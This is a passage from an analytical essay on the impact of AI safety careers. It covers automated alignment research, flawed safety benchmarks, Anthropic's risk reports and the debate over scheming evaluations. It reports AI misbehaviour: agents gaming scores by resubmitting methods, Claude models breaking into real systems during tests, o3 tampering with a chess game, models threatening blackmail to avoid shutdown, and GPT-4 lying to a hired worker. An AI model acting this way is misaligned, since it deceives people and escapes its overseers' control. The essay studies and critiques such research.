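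Together, the two rates point towards more crowding. If steady 25% staff growth means 25% more vacancies each year, applicants per vacancy rise by a factor of 1.44 a year (1.8/1.25) and double in just under two years. In the exponential model, the value of one more application would fall by about 31% a year. With a heavy tail of α = 2, it would fall by 17% a year, while the gain to the field from each successful candidate would rise by 20% a year.

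MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when there were roughly 23 applicants per place, about 14 of whom completed every stage. MATS also reports that its fellows' technical ability has consistently risen, as expected with a larger pool. Some of the extra competition therefore benefits the field, though it is unpleasant for applicants.

Training places are also growing. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, which would produce 360 fellows a year with cohorts of 120. Adding 25% to the 600 technical staff counted in 2025 would create 150 new posts a year, or 300 if there are really closer to 1,200 staff. The comparison is rough, because people leaving the field free up more posts, and some fellows go into governance or start organisations. But MATS is only one of several programmes, and their graduates are unlikely to all find safety jobs.

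Applications are an imperfect measure of supply. The same person may apply to several programmes and reapply the next year, and MATS notes that its figures for separate research tracks overlap because applicants can choose more than one. A better-known programme can also attract more applications even if no more people want to enter the field.

Hiring seems more likely to be held back by a shortage of something like managers or well-defined projects than by a shortage of good candidates. If good candidates were the main constraint, more applicants would lead to more posts, and the same numbers would fit the optimistic story. But the rapid rise in both the number and the ability of applicants should then have sped up hiring, and the staff figures don't show that. Someone who can manage people or define projects is harder to replace than one more strong applicant for a research post. MATS appears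 to have recognised this, since its autumn 2026 programme has a new track for founders and field-builders.

### Replacement by AI

All of this assumes that another person would do the work if the engineer didn't. For some safety research, a group of AI agents may soon do it instead, and agents already do well on a narrow class of problems.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

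For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead, which cost about $130 at about $4 an hour per agent, excluding the cost of the processors. A single human idea could cost $1,200 at the researchers' rate of $150 an hour.

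The contest favoured the agents, because the humans had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so reflects some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. But this leaves people less to do than it may seem, since in a separate comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

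The success also doesn't seem confined to small models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment test covering only the same ten faults, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

If the engineer's new team mostly reduces faults that existing tests can measure, she should expect to become more replaceable during her five years there. Work that AI agents could do for a few hundred dollars next year is worth only what the world gains by having it a year sooner. The same is true of the runner-up's work, so the danger of displacing a better person shrinks. Her salary then becomes the larger concern, because it could pay for many agents or for a person doing work that agents can't do.

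Somebody had to build a test before agents had anything to optimise, and Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. Somebody also has to watch the agents. A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect serious problems with automated alignment research when its results are hard to check. Even if the AI agents doing this research aren't trying to sabotage it, they could produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, leaving the developers wrongly confident. People who could find such errors would be very hard to replace, but employers may have trouble recognising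 these people, since experienced safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are good.

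## How weak research can do harm

Some weak research will get past even experienced reviewers, and some of it could be the engineer's. It could waste the time of people who read it and build on it, put off talented people thinking of joining the field, or persuade a developer or a regulator that an AI system is safer than it is.

Weak papers that are correct but add almost nothing can waste time and make the field look mediocre. False assurance comes from papers that are wrong, or from tests that don't measure what people think they measure.

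### What a weak paper costs its readers

Suppose the engineer publishes a new way to detect deception in language models, and her main result is a statistical fluke. Four reviewers spend five hours each on the paper, 300 people spend five minutes on the abstract, and 60 people spend two hours reading the whole thing. That is 165 hours, about a month of one person's work. If two other teams each spend three person-months extending the method before they realise that it doesn't work, the total rises to about seven months. These numbers are invented, but a wrong paper probably does most of its damage this way, when people like it enough to build on it.

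A dull paper does less harm, because people soon stop reading it, but the harm adds up over many papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that in subjects that publish many papers a year, the same papers tend to remain the most cited. New papers struggle to get published, read and cited unless they refer to work that everyone already cites, and the few that become famous don't do so by gradually attracting attention. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) reports Chu and Evans's explanation that researchers with too much to read compare a new paper with ideas they already know instead of judging it on its merits.

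Chu and Evans counted papers without assessing their quality. A good paper presumably takes up as much attention as a bad one, so the case against publishing a mediocre paper is only that readers get less in return. The pattern may also have another cause. Chu and Evans accept in their *Supplementary Information* that they can't rule out the passage of time, since a field might both settle on a canon and publish more papers as it ages. AI safety is small and young by these standards, but many of its papers compete for reviewers and readers with the rest of machine learning, which is an enormous field.

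Peer review, which is meant to stop weak papers before they reach most readers, works badly in machine learning. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes overworked academics increasingly handing the job to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell an AI reviewer to be favourable. Partly because even the fastest conferences take about three months, many safety researchers skip peer review and post preprints or write on LessWrong, an online forum, which leaves readers to check the work themselves.

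AI writing tools probably make that checking slower. *IdeaTaste* found that AI models come closer to human researchers in presentation than in substance, so a reader who used to discard bad papers for their bad writing may now have to work through the method to find the flaws.

### Does only the best research matter?

A common reply is that poor papers hardly matter, because people forget them and science advances through its best results, any one of which can change a field. On this view, the engineer should publish freely, because each attempt might produce something excellent and takes nothing away from what the field already has.

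This works if people can find the excellent paper. Suppose a share *s* of all papers is good. Readers skim the abstracts and pick out a share *h* of the good papers and a share *f* of the bad ones to read in full. The proportion of good papers among those they read in full is then

sh / (sh + (1 − s)f).

A strong filter might pick out 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones, while a weak filter might pick out 60% of good papers and 40% of bad ones. The table shows how many papers someone has to read in full, on average, to find one good one.

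| | One paper in 5 is good | One paper in 20 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Weak filter | 3.7 | 13.7 |

A large number of mediocre papers is merely a nuisance if the field filters research well. Otherwise, most people will give up long before they reach a good paper, or will read only authors they already know.

Filters work well where people can check a result quickly. A blog post on Chu and Evans's findings, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for tools that a small lab can test on its own. CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and deep learning both spread fast through crowded fields. Some safety work is also easy to check. If the engineer claims that her method halves the rate at which a small model lies, somebody else can test it next week. But nobody can yet test whether the method will still work on systems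 far more capable than today's, which are the ones that worry people most. The language experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work, but an experiment could at least settle that question.

Without such checks, work spreads if the typical researcher finds it convincing. Before psychology's replication crisis, some people in the field knew enough statistics to distrust some of its most famous findings, but the findings spread anyway because most of their colleagues didn't. Optimists reply that more researchers also produce more ideas, which a field with only a handful of research agendas needs. Both could be true, since a field can produce more good ideas while getting worse at recognizing them.

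The great majority of weak papers probably do little harm, because hardly anybody reads them. A weak paper can do harm when people act on it before other researchers have had time to evaluate it, as a company trying to meet a release date might.

### The field's standing with newcomers

80,000 Hours points out that a CV listing five papers in top journals can look better than one listing the same five plus ten that nobody would publish. Outsiders seem to judge a field by its typical work too. If newcomers add thirty papers of quality 3 to a topic that has ten of quality 8, total quality rises from 80 to 170, but the average falls from 8 to 4.25. A strong student may well judge the topic by that average and choose another.

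Many academics have been unimpressed by AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues, so they tend to reinvent existing methods. It's hard to tell how much of this distrust comes from weak papers, because the complaints are at least as much about the field's insularity and its stranger ideas.

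Whatever its cause, the distrust isn't keeping many people away from AI safety, which Saphra now calls a "super, super hot topic" among students. But 80,000 Hours is worried about the most promising students, who have the most alternatives, and the field's popularity doesn't show whether they are being deterred. The rising technical ability of MATS fellows is a good sign. 80,000 Hours supports its argument with reasoning but doesn't estimate how many good students weak papers deter.

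80,000 Hours says that reputation matters much less in a large, established field, and that work is probably fine to publish if a respected journal or other experts have approved it. An engineer who is unsure can share a draft privately with a few people. 80,000 Hours is also right to warn against perfectionism, because if everyone published only their most attractive results, newcomers would repeat failures that others could have told them about.

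### How a test gives false assurance

A safety test does harm when it leads somebody to take a risk that they would otherwise have avoided. Say a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous fault. The engineer's test never fails a sound model and, she believes, catches 80% of faulty ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

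Now suppose the test actually catches only 20% of faulty models. The same calculation, with a miss rate of 0.8 instead of 0.2, gives 8.2%. A developer that doesn't know this and is willing to release at 5% will go ahead, though it would have waited without the test.

A flawed safety test does harm only if someone trusts it and that trust changes a decision. If a developer would have released a model anyway, the test made no difference. Most flawed tests probably never change a decision.

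A test can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score per model. This score was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones.

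| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by an AI model | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
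| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA scores tracked general capability about as closely as scores on one maths test track scores on another. The maths sections of the two main American college entrance tests, for example, have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. On sycophancy, however, the more capable models did worse.

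Small differences in a measure can change what it captures. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Calibration error, which measures this directly, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, a popular alternative, also reflects how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. It is a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly measures accuracy.

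Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low, but with 26 models, a measured 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 70%. The uncertainty is larger still because several of the models are closely related. The figures around 80% are much more reliable. Even when the correlation is high, the better-scoring model may be safer, because a model that understands questions better may cause fewer accidents. But its score would have gone up without any safety research, so the score is no evidence that the safety researchers had an impact.

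### Since 2024

Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities. Since then, people have worried more about models that have been trained on a test or can recognise it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI treats fixed tests as one source of evidence among several. It also monitors models during training and use, and runs audits in which people try to make a model misbehave. These extra checks can reveal problems in a model that does well on a familiar test.

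Developers and researchers can also read too much into a sound measure. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, published a measure that expresses a model's ability as the time humans need for the tasks it can do. The measure became very popular, but nine months later one of its main authors complained in a note (METR, 2026) that many people overstate its precision and wrongly think it gives the time an AI can work unsupervised. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about 34% of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training, though it's unclear how many of these tasks METR used. Having seen the solutions would make models look more capable than they are. This could frighten people unnecessarily or send researchers after the wrong problem, but it would be unlikely to make anyone feel too safe.

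A failed check at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 did give false reassurance, and its consequences are easier to trace. On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment, so they did have access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and that the search missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

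The mistake delayed disclosure of that incident by about six weeks. Anthropic also had to run a second search, this time of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. Preparing material for outside review exposed the gap before METR had reviewed anything.

The explanation of the incidents needed correcting too. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, the company also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A legislator who believed the letter would have wanted better-run tests, and might not have asked how Anthropic trains its models. There is no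 sign that Congress acted on the letter before the correction, so the harm may have been slight.

### What outside reviewers can catch

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a much more elaborate assurance, with eight claims to support the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

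METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mostly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

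A poor argument can do harm even when its conclusion is correct. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, that reason will stop applying as they become more capable. A developer that credits its alignment tests instead could use the same argument for the next model and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

METR had found the reasoning too weak before, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the August report's version of that claim. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

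Reviewers depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for the later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its staff came from frontier AI companies, so METR is less independent of the developers than an auditor ideally would be. Even so, an outsider who can read the full argument can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow, and METR seems to have been most useful in doing this.

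### Which harm is largest?

False assurance is probably the largest of the three harms on average, although it is the least likely to happen. The wrong paper that two teams built on wasted about 1,100 hours. Suppose a release that goes badly does damage equivalent to ten million hours of work, which is more than 5,000 people's work for a year. If a weak study has more than about a one in 9,000 chance of causing such a release, its expected harm from false assurance is greater than its expected harm from wasted time. The chance may well be lower than that for a workshop paper that no developer reads, but it is almost certainly higher for a test that a company runs before every release. The engineer's new team might ask her to build such a test.

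Wasted time ranks next because it is common and harmful even when nothing worse follows. Damage to the field's reputation is probably the smallest harm now that so many people want to join, though a single bad paper could still matter to a research topic that only three people work on.

A capable researcher is less likely to waste people's time or embarrass the field, because she writes fewer dull papers and catches more flukes. Her ability does least to keep her from giving false assurance. Competent people built TruthfulQA and QuALITY, and both benchmarks worked as designed. A developer is also more likely to rely on a test from someone with a strong record, and less likely to ask anyone else to check it.

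## How mistaken opinions and misleading framing can do harm

A strong record also makes people more likely to believe what the engineer says in a talk, on a forum or over lunch, where there is usually no experiment for anyone to repeat. If she wrongly concludes that a line of research is hopeless, for example, other people may adopt her opinion. She can also mislead people through framing, when she can defend each statement she makes but her audience still comes away believing something false.

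Suppose a researcher tells a model to win a negotiation at any cost, and it lies in 3 of 100 attempts. If she concludes that it will lie to ordinary customers, and it won't, her opinion is mistaken. If she writes that a leading AI model deceived people in pursuit of its goal, her statement is defensible but misleading, because most readers will assume that nobody told the model to win at any cost.

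The harm from a mistaken opinion or misleading framing grows with the influence of the person who shares it. A student who is wrong about a research topic may waste a year of his own time. If the same mistake appears in the essays that newcomers read first, dozens of people could each waste a year.

### Being right four times in five

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, once listed ways his work might turn out to have made the world worse, including by arguing persuasively for wrong conclusions. If he is 80% confident in a view and moves people towards it, there is a 20% chance that he has pushed them the wrong way, and he thought this was certain to happen on some issues. Over ten unrelated issues, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

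But his listeners would sometimes have been wrong without him. Persuading them lowers their error rate to 20% if it would otherwise have been 40%, but raises it to 20% if it would have been 10%.

How sure he leaves his listeners also matters. The Brier score measures this by squaring the gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, so 0 is perfect and someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The table shows the expected score of a listener who starts at 50%.

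| How often the speaker is right | Listener stays at 50% | Listener becomes 80% sure | Listener becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

A speaker who is right 80% of the time and conveys his uncertainty cuts his listeners' expected error by about a third. If he slightly overestimates his accuracy and is right only 70% of the time, he still helps listeners who become 80% sure, but he harms those who become certain. Overclaiming can therefore make a useful opinion harmful even if its conclusion stays the same.

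The score treats all errors alike, which isn't always reasonable. If acting on a wrong conclusion does more than four times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, being right 80% of the time isn't enough to justify acting. The harm will rarely be that large relative to the benefit for advice about which benchmark to use, but it could be for advice that a system is safe to release. In most other cases, people would presumably have been worse informed if Christiano had said nothing.

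### When everyone defers to the same person

Suppose nine researchers each have a 70% chance of being right about a question, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right 90% of the time. If a persuasive colleague who is right 80% of the time convinces all nine, each of them becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. Convincing five would have the same effect on the majority, because five of nine is a majority.

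The mistake also becomes harder to correct. The chance that all nine are wrong together, leaving nobody to object, rises from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5. The loss is smaller in practice because researchers read the same posts and talk to the same people, so their errors were never independent. Christiano had a similar worry, that people might feel they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously.

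80,000 Hours suggests distinguishing your impression, which is what seems right to you, from your all-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account. When the stakes are high, the engineer should usually act on her all-considered view. But if she shares only that view, she may be repeating her colleagues' opinions to them, and they may mistake this for independent support.

People also draw conclusions from what a respected person does. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, outsiders could easily have concluded that the company had safety under control. Christiano (2026) tried to prevent this in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he didn't think the company, or the industry, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable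 level.

### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Some of the field's most alarming claims have come from research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies these risks, compared this research with attempts to teach apes language. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), argued that much of the evidence was too weak to settle whether current models scheme.

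In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had invented. Researchers wrote down feats like this without asking how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist, had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded every interaction, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the whole field.

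Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdotes in scheming research, along with missing control conditions, vague theories and exaggerated language. For example, one study reported that models hacked a chess game to avoid losing. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In another study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities, though it may only show that models follow instructions.

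A menacing scenario can make a model's ordinary behaviour look sinister. If a model gets contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend, it will be inconsistent about which instruction it follows, and nobody will worry. If the instructions are to finish some maths problems at all costs and to shut itself down, the same inconsistency looks like a will to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues also worried about groupthink, because most of the papers came from a small, close-knit group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon. This is the same problem as with the nine researchers, except that people who start with the same expectations can agree without deferring to one another.

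Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on several of the studies, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He thought the need for controls depended on the claim. Researchers need controls to find out how likely a model is to misbehave, because they can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. But a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model always behaves well.

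Hubinger rejected the complaint about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose crimes on stage are little evidence of the actor's own desires. Hubinger replied that users mostly meet one character, the assistant, so its beliefs and desires matter a great deal for safety. He has a point, especially since deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs. But his argument works better for a model's usual behaviour than for a role a researcher has written for it.

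Other researchers objected to the breadth of the critique. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer, for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that he felt his work had been lumped in with weaker research. But Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control condition in a study Greenblatt led and said their criticisms didn't apply to every paper.

They also anticipated the objection that people should accept weak evidence early because so much is at stake. They agreed that models change so quickly that a study with every possible control might come out too late to be useful. But they thought that judging evidence by the importance of its conclusion encourages groupthink, and that work that isn't credible hurts the entire field. The engineer can act on both concerns, since a weak early result may justify running a better experiment even when it isn't yet a good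 reason to believe the claim.

Later work has mostly supported the call for rigour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of model answers using different AI judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unusual data about unpopular tastes in art and design, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% after training on harmful data may therefore have found very little. These findings do not rule out scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts many of the limitations and proposes monitoring real incidents as well, but still treats the observed behaviour as a genuine concern.

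### How caveats disappear

In May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave each model a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had deliberately closed off the harmless options. If a model decided to email the chief executive, for instance, they added a line saying he was on a plane. Most of the news coverage did not emphasise this, and the finding came up in Congress.

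Hubinger said that the researchers had put the artificial set-up "front-and-centre" and shouldn't necessarily be blamed for other people's misreadings. That seems fair as a judgement of their honesty, but net impact includes the misreadings, or at least the predictable ones, and a blackmailing chatbot was always likely to make headlines. Lynch said the team had wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people.

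David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, soon cited the critique without its caveats, as evidence that the tests used a flawed method "designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. They probably could not have prevented this kind of attack by staying silent, because the weaknesses were real and a hostile critic might have found them first.

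In its safety documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI described how the model had got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the documentation left out that researchers had told the model to hire a human, given it a TaskRabbit account and a false name, and dealt with the site on its behalf. The omission was misleading, and the story became false when the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had accessed the site itself.

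The model did invent the excuse about its eyesight, so leaving the episode out would have hidden something worth knowing. Publishing it with one more sentence about the researchers' part would have been better than omitting it or publishing it as it was.

Correcting an exaggeration can produce another one. The Quanta Magazine essay concluded that there was no reason to fear that AIs would trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown unless somebody told them to. That is a very strong claim to draw from a few badly told stories and conversations with sceptical experts. The magazine also had to correct the essay's account of how humans had guided GPT-4.

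The net effect of alarming messages about AI is hard to estimate. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* claims that activism can polarise people against the cause, but offers no measurements. It also considers whether failed predictions of doom would damage the field's credibility, and says this is probably not a major factor because many safety researchers no longer make such predictions confidently.

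### First impressions that last

When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, and donating much of the salary. Its staff thought this was a good option but weren't confident that it was the best one. The idea easily attracted publicity, though, and they took advantage of that. 80,000 Hours has since said several times that most people shouldn't earn to give, but many people still think it's the organisation's top recommendation.

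80,000 Hours gives several reasons for this. Most people who hear of an organisation pay it little attention, so they never hear the correction. Journalists look up what earlier journalists wrote. A bold idea attracts people who agree with it and then help to keep it going. A careful message can also lose its qualifications as it spreads, until "some people should consider this" becomes "everyone should do this".

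The association later became more harmful. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning to give. When FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2022, the scandal damaged the reputation of the causes he had claimed to support. Nobody at 80,000 Hours could have foreseen that particular scandal years earlier, so it is better evidence of the harm that resulted than of whether the original decision was good.

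Complete silence would probably have been worse, because an organisation nobody has heard of can't help many people. Waiting for a story that matched its actual advice might have been better. But the publicity also brought in readers, and nobody can know how many would have come for a duller message.

Good first impressions can last too. If the engineer is the first person to explain a new risk to a group of legislators, and she does it well, the people who come after her will benefit. She can also do lasting harm by being the first to present an idea she hasn't finished thinking through.

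### The unilateralist's curse

A group can do something harmful even when each member's judgement is reasonable. Suppose ten researchers could each take an action alone, such as publishing a dangerous finding, and its true value is −1. Each researcher estimates that value with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

One person deciding alone has to err upwards by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten people does so is

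1 − 0.841¹⁰ = 82%.

If ten people can each take a harmful act, it is more likely to happen than if only one can. In a simple model, the act's true value is −1, each person's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is positive acts. One person alone would act about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent people acts is about 82%. If the harm is the same however many people act, the expected harm is about five times greater with ten people, although none of them is more careless. On average, the most optimistic of the ten estimates the act's value at about +0.5, so she sincerely believes she is doing good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the unilateralist's curse.

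The curse depends on who has to agree. The next table compares the harmful act with an equally good one.

| Who has to favour the act | Harmful act goes ahead (value −1) | Good act goes ahead (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One person deciding alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of ten | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten | Almost never | 18% |

Letting any one member veto the act is as bad as letting any one member take it, because the group then misses 82% of its good opportunities. Majority voting works very well here, but only because the members' errors are independent. If all ten made the same error, they would act like one person, and the harmful act would go ahead 16% of the time under every rule. Shared opinions therefore weaken the curse but make majority decisions worse.

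If the engineer privately decides never to act, at least one of the other nine will still act 79% of the time. Her restraint alone therefore achieves little, and a shared understanding that people check with each other first would help more.

In Bostrom's example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Silence would clearly have been better, since nobody can take back the information. When a finding is less extreme, such as a flaw in a widely used system, telling only the people who can fix it may prevent the harm that either publication or silence would cause.

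Mistakes in public statements are usually easier to correct, because others can reply. If the engineer posts a bad argument about interpretability, her colleagues may refute it by the next day. The curse is a bigger problem when she seems to speak for the whole field, or when her audience won't see the reply. A legislator who meets one AI safety researcher a year may get his opinion of the field from whoever was most eager to talk to him.

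### Annoying the wrong person

People working on AI safety can also do harm just by annoying someone. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky as saying that somebody might do great safety work but really annoy one person, and "that might be the reason we all go extinct". He said he had heard many stories of people annoying someone at the wrong moment.

In 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis realised that more patients would survive if doctors washed their hands, and infections on his unit plummeted. After miscommunications and political fights in the hospital, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank, demoted him and gave up handwashing. Keeping quiet would have helped nobody, but 80,000 Hours argues that clearer communication and better relationships with his colleagues might have saved thousands of lives.

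Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic's models went offline partly because of personality clashes between the company and the US government. But its sources disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to deal with a concern Amazon had raised. The dispute evidently also involved security and export controls, and it's easy to exaggerate the role of personal dislike afterwards.

For the engineer, most of these effects should cancel out in expectation. A chance remark could put off an important official or win one over, and she can't tell in advance which it will do. The effects of rudeness don't cancel out, because it predictably makes hostility more likely, and it is fairly easy to avoid. Fear of annoying people is a poor reason to withhold a real safety concern, though it may justify thinking about how to raise it.

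### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Employees can influence the public debate anonymously. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions.

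Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

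Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposes handing governance to AI, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

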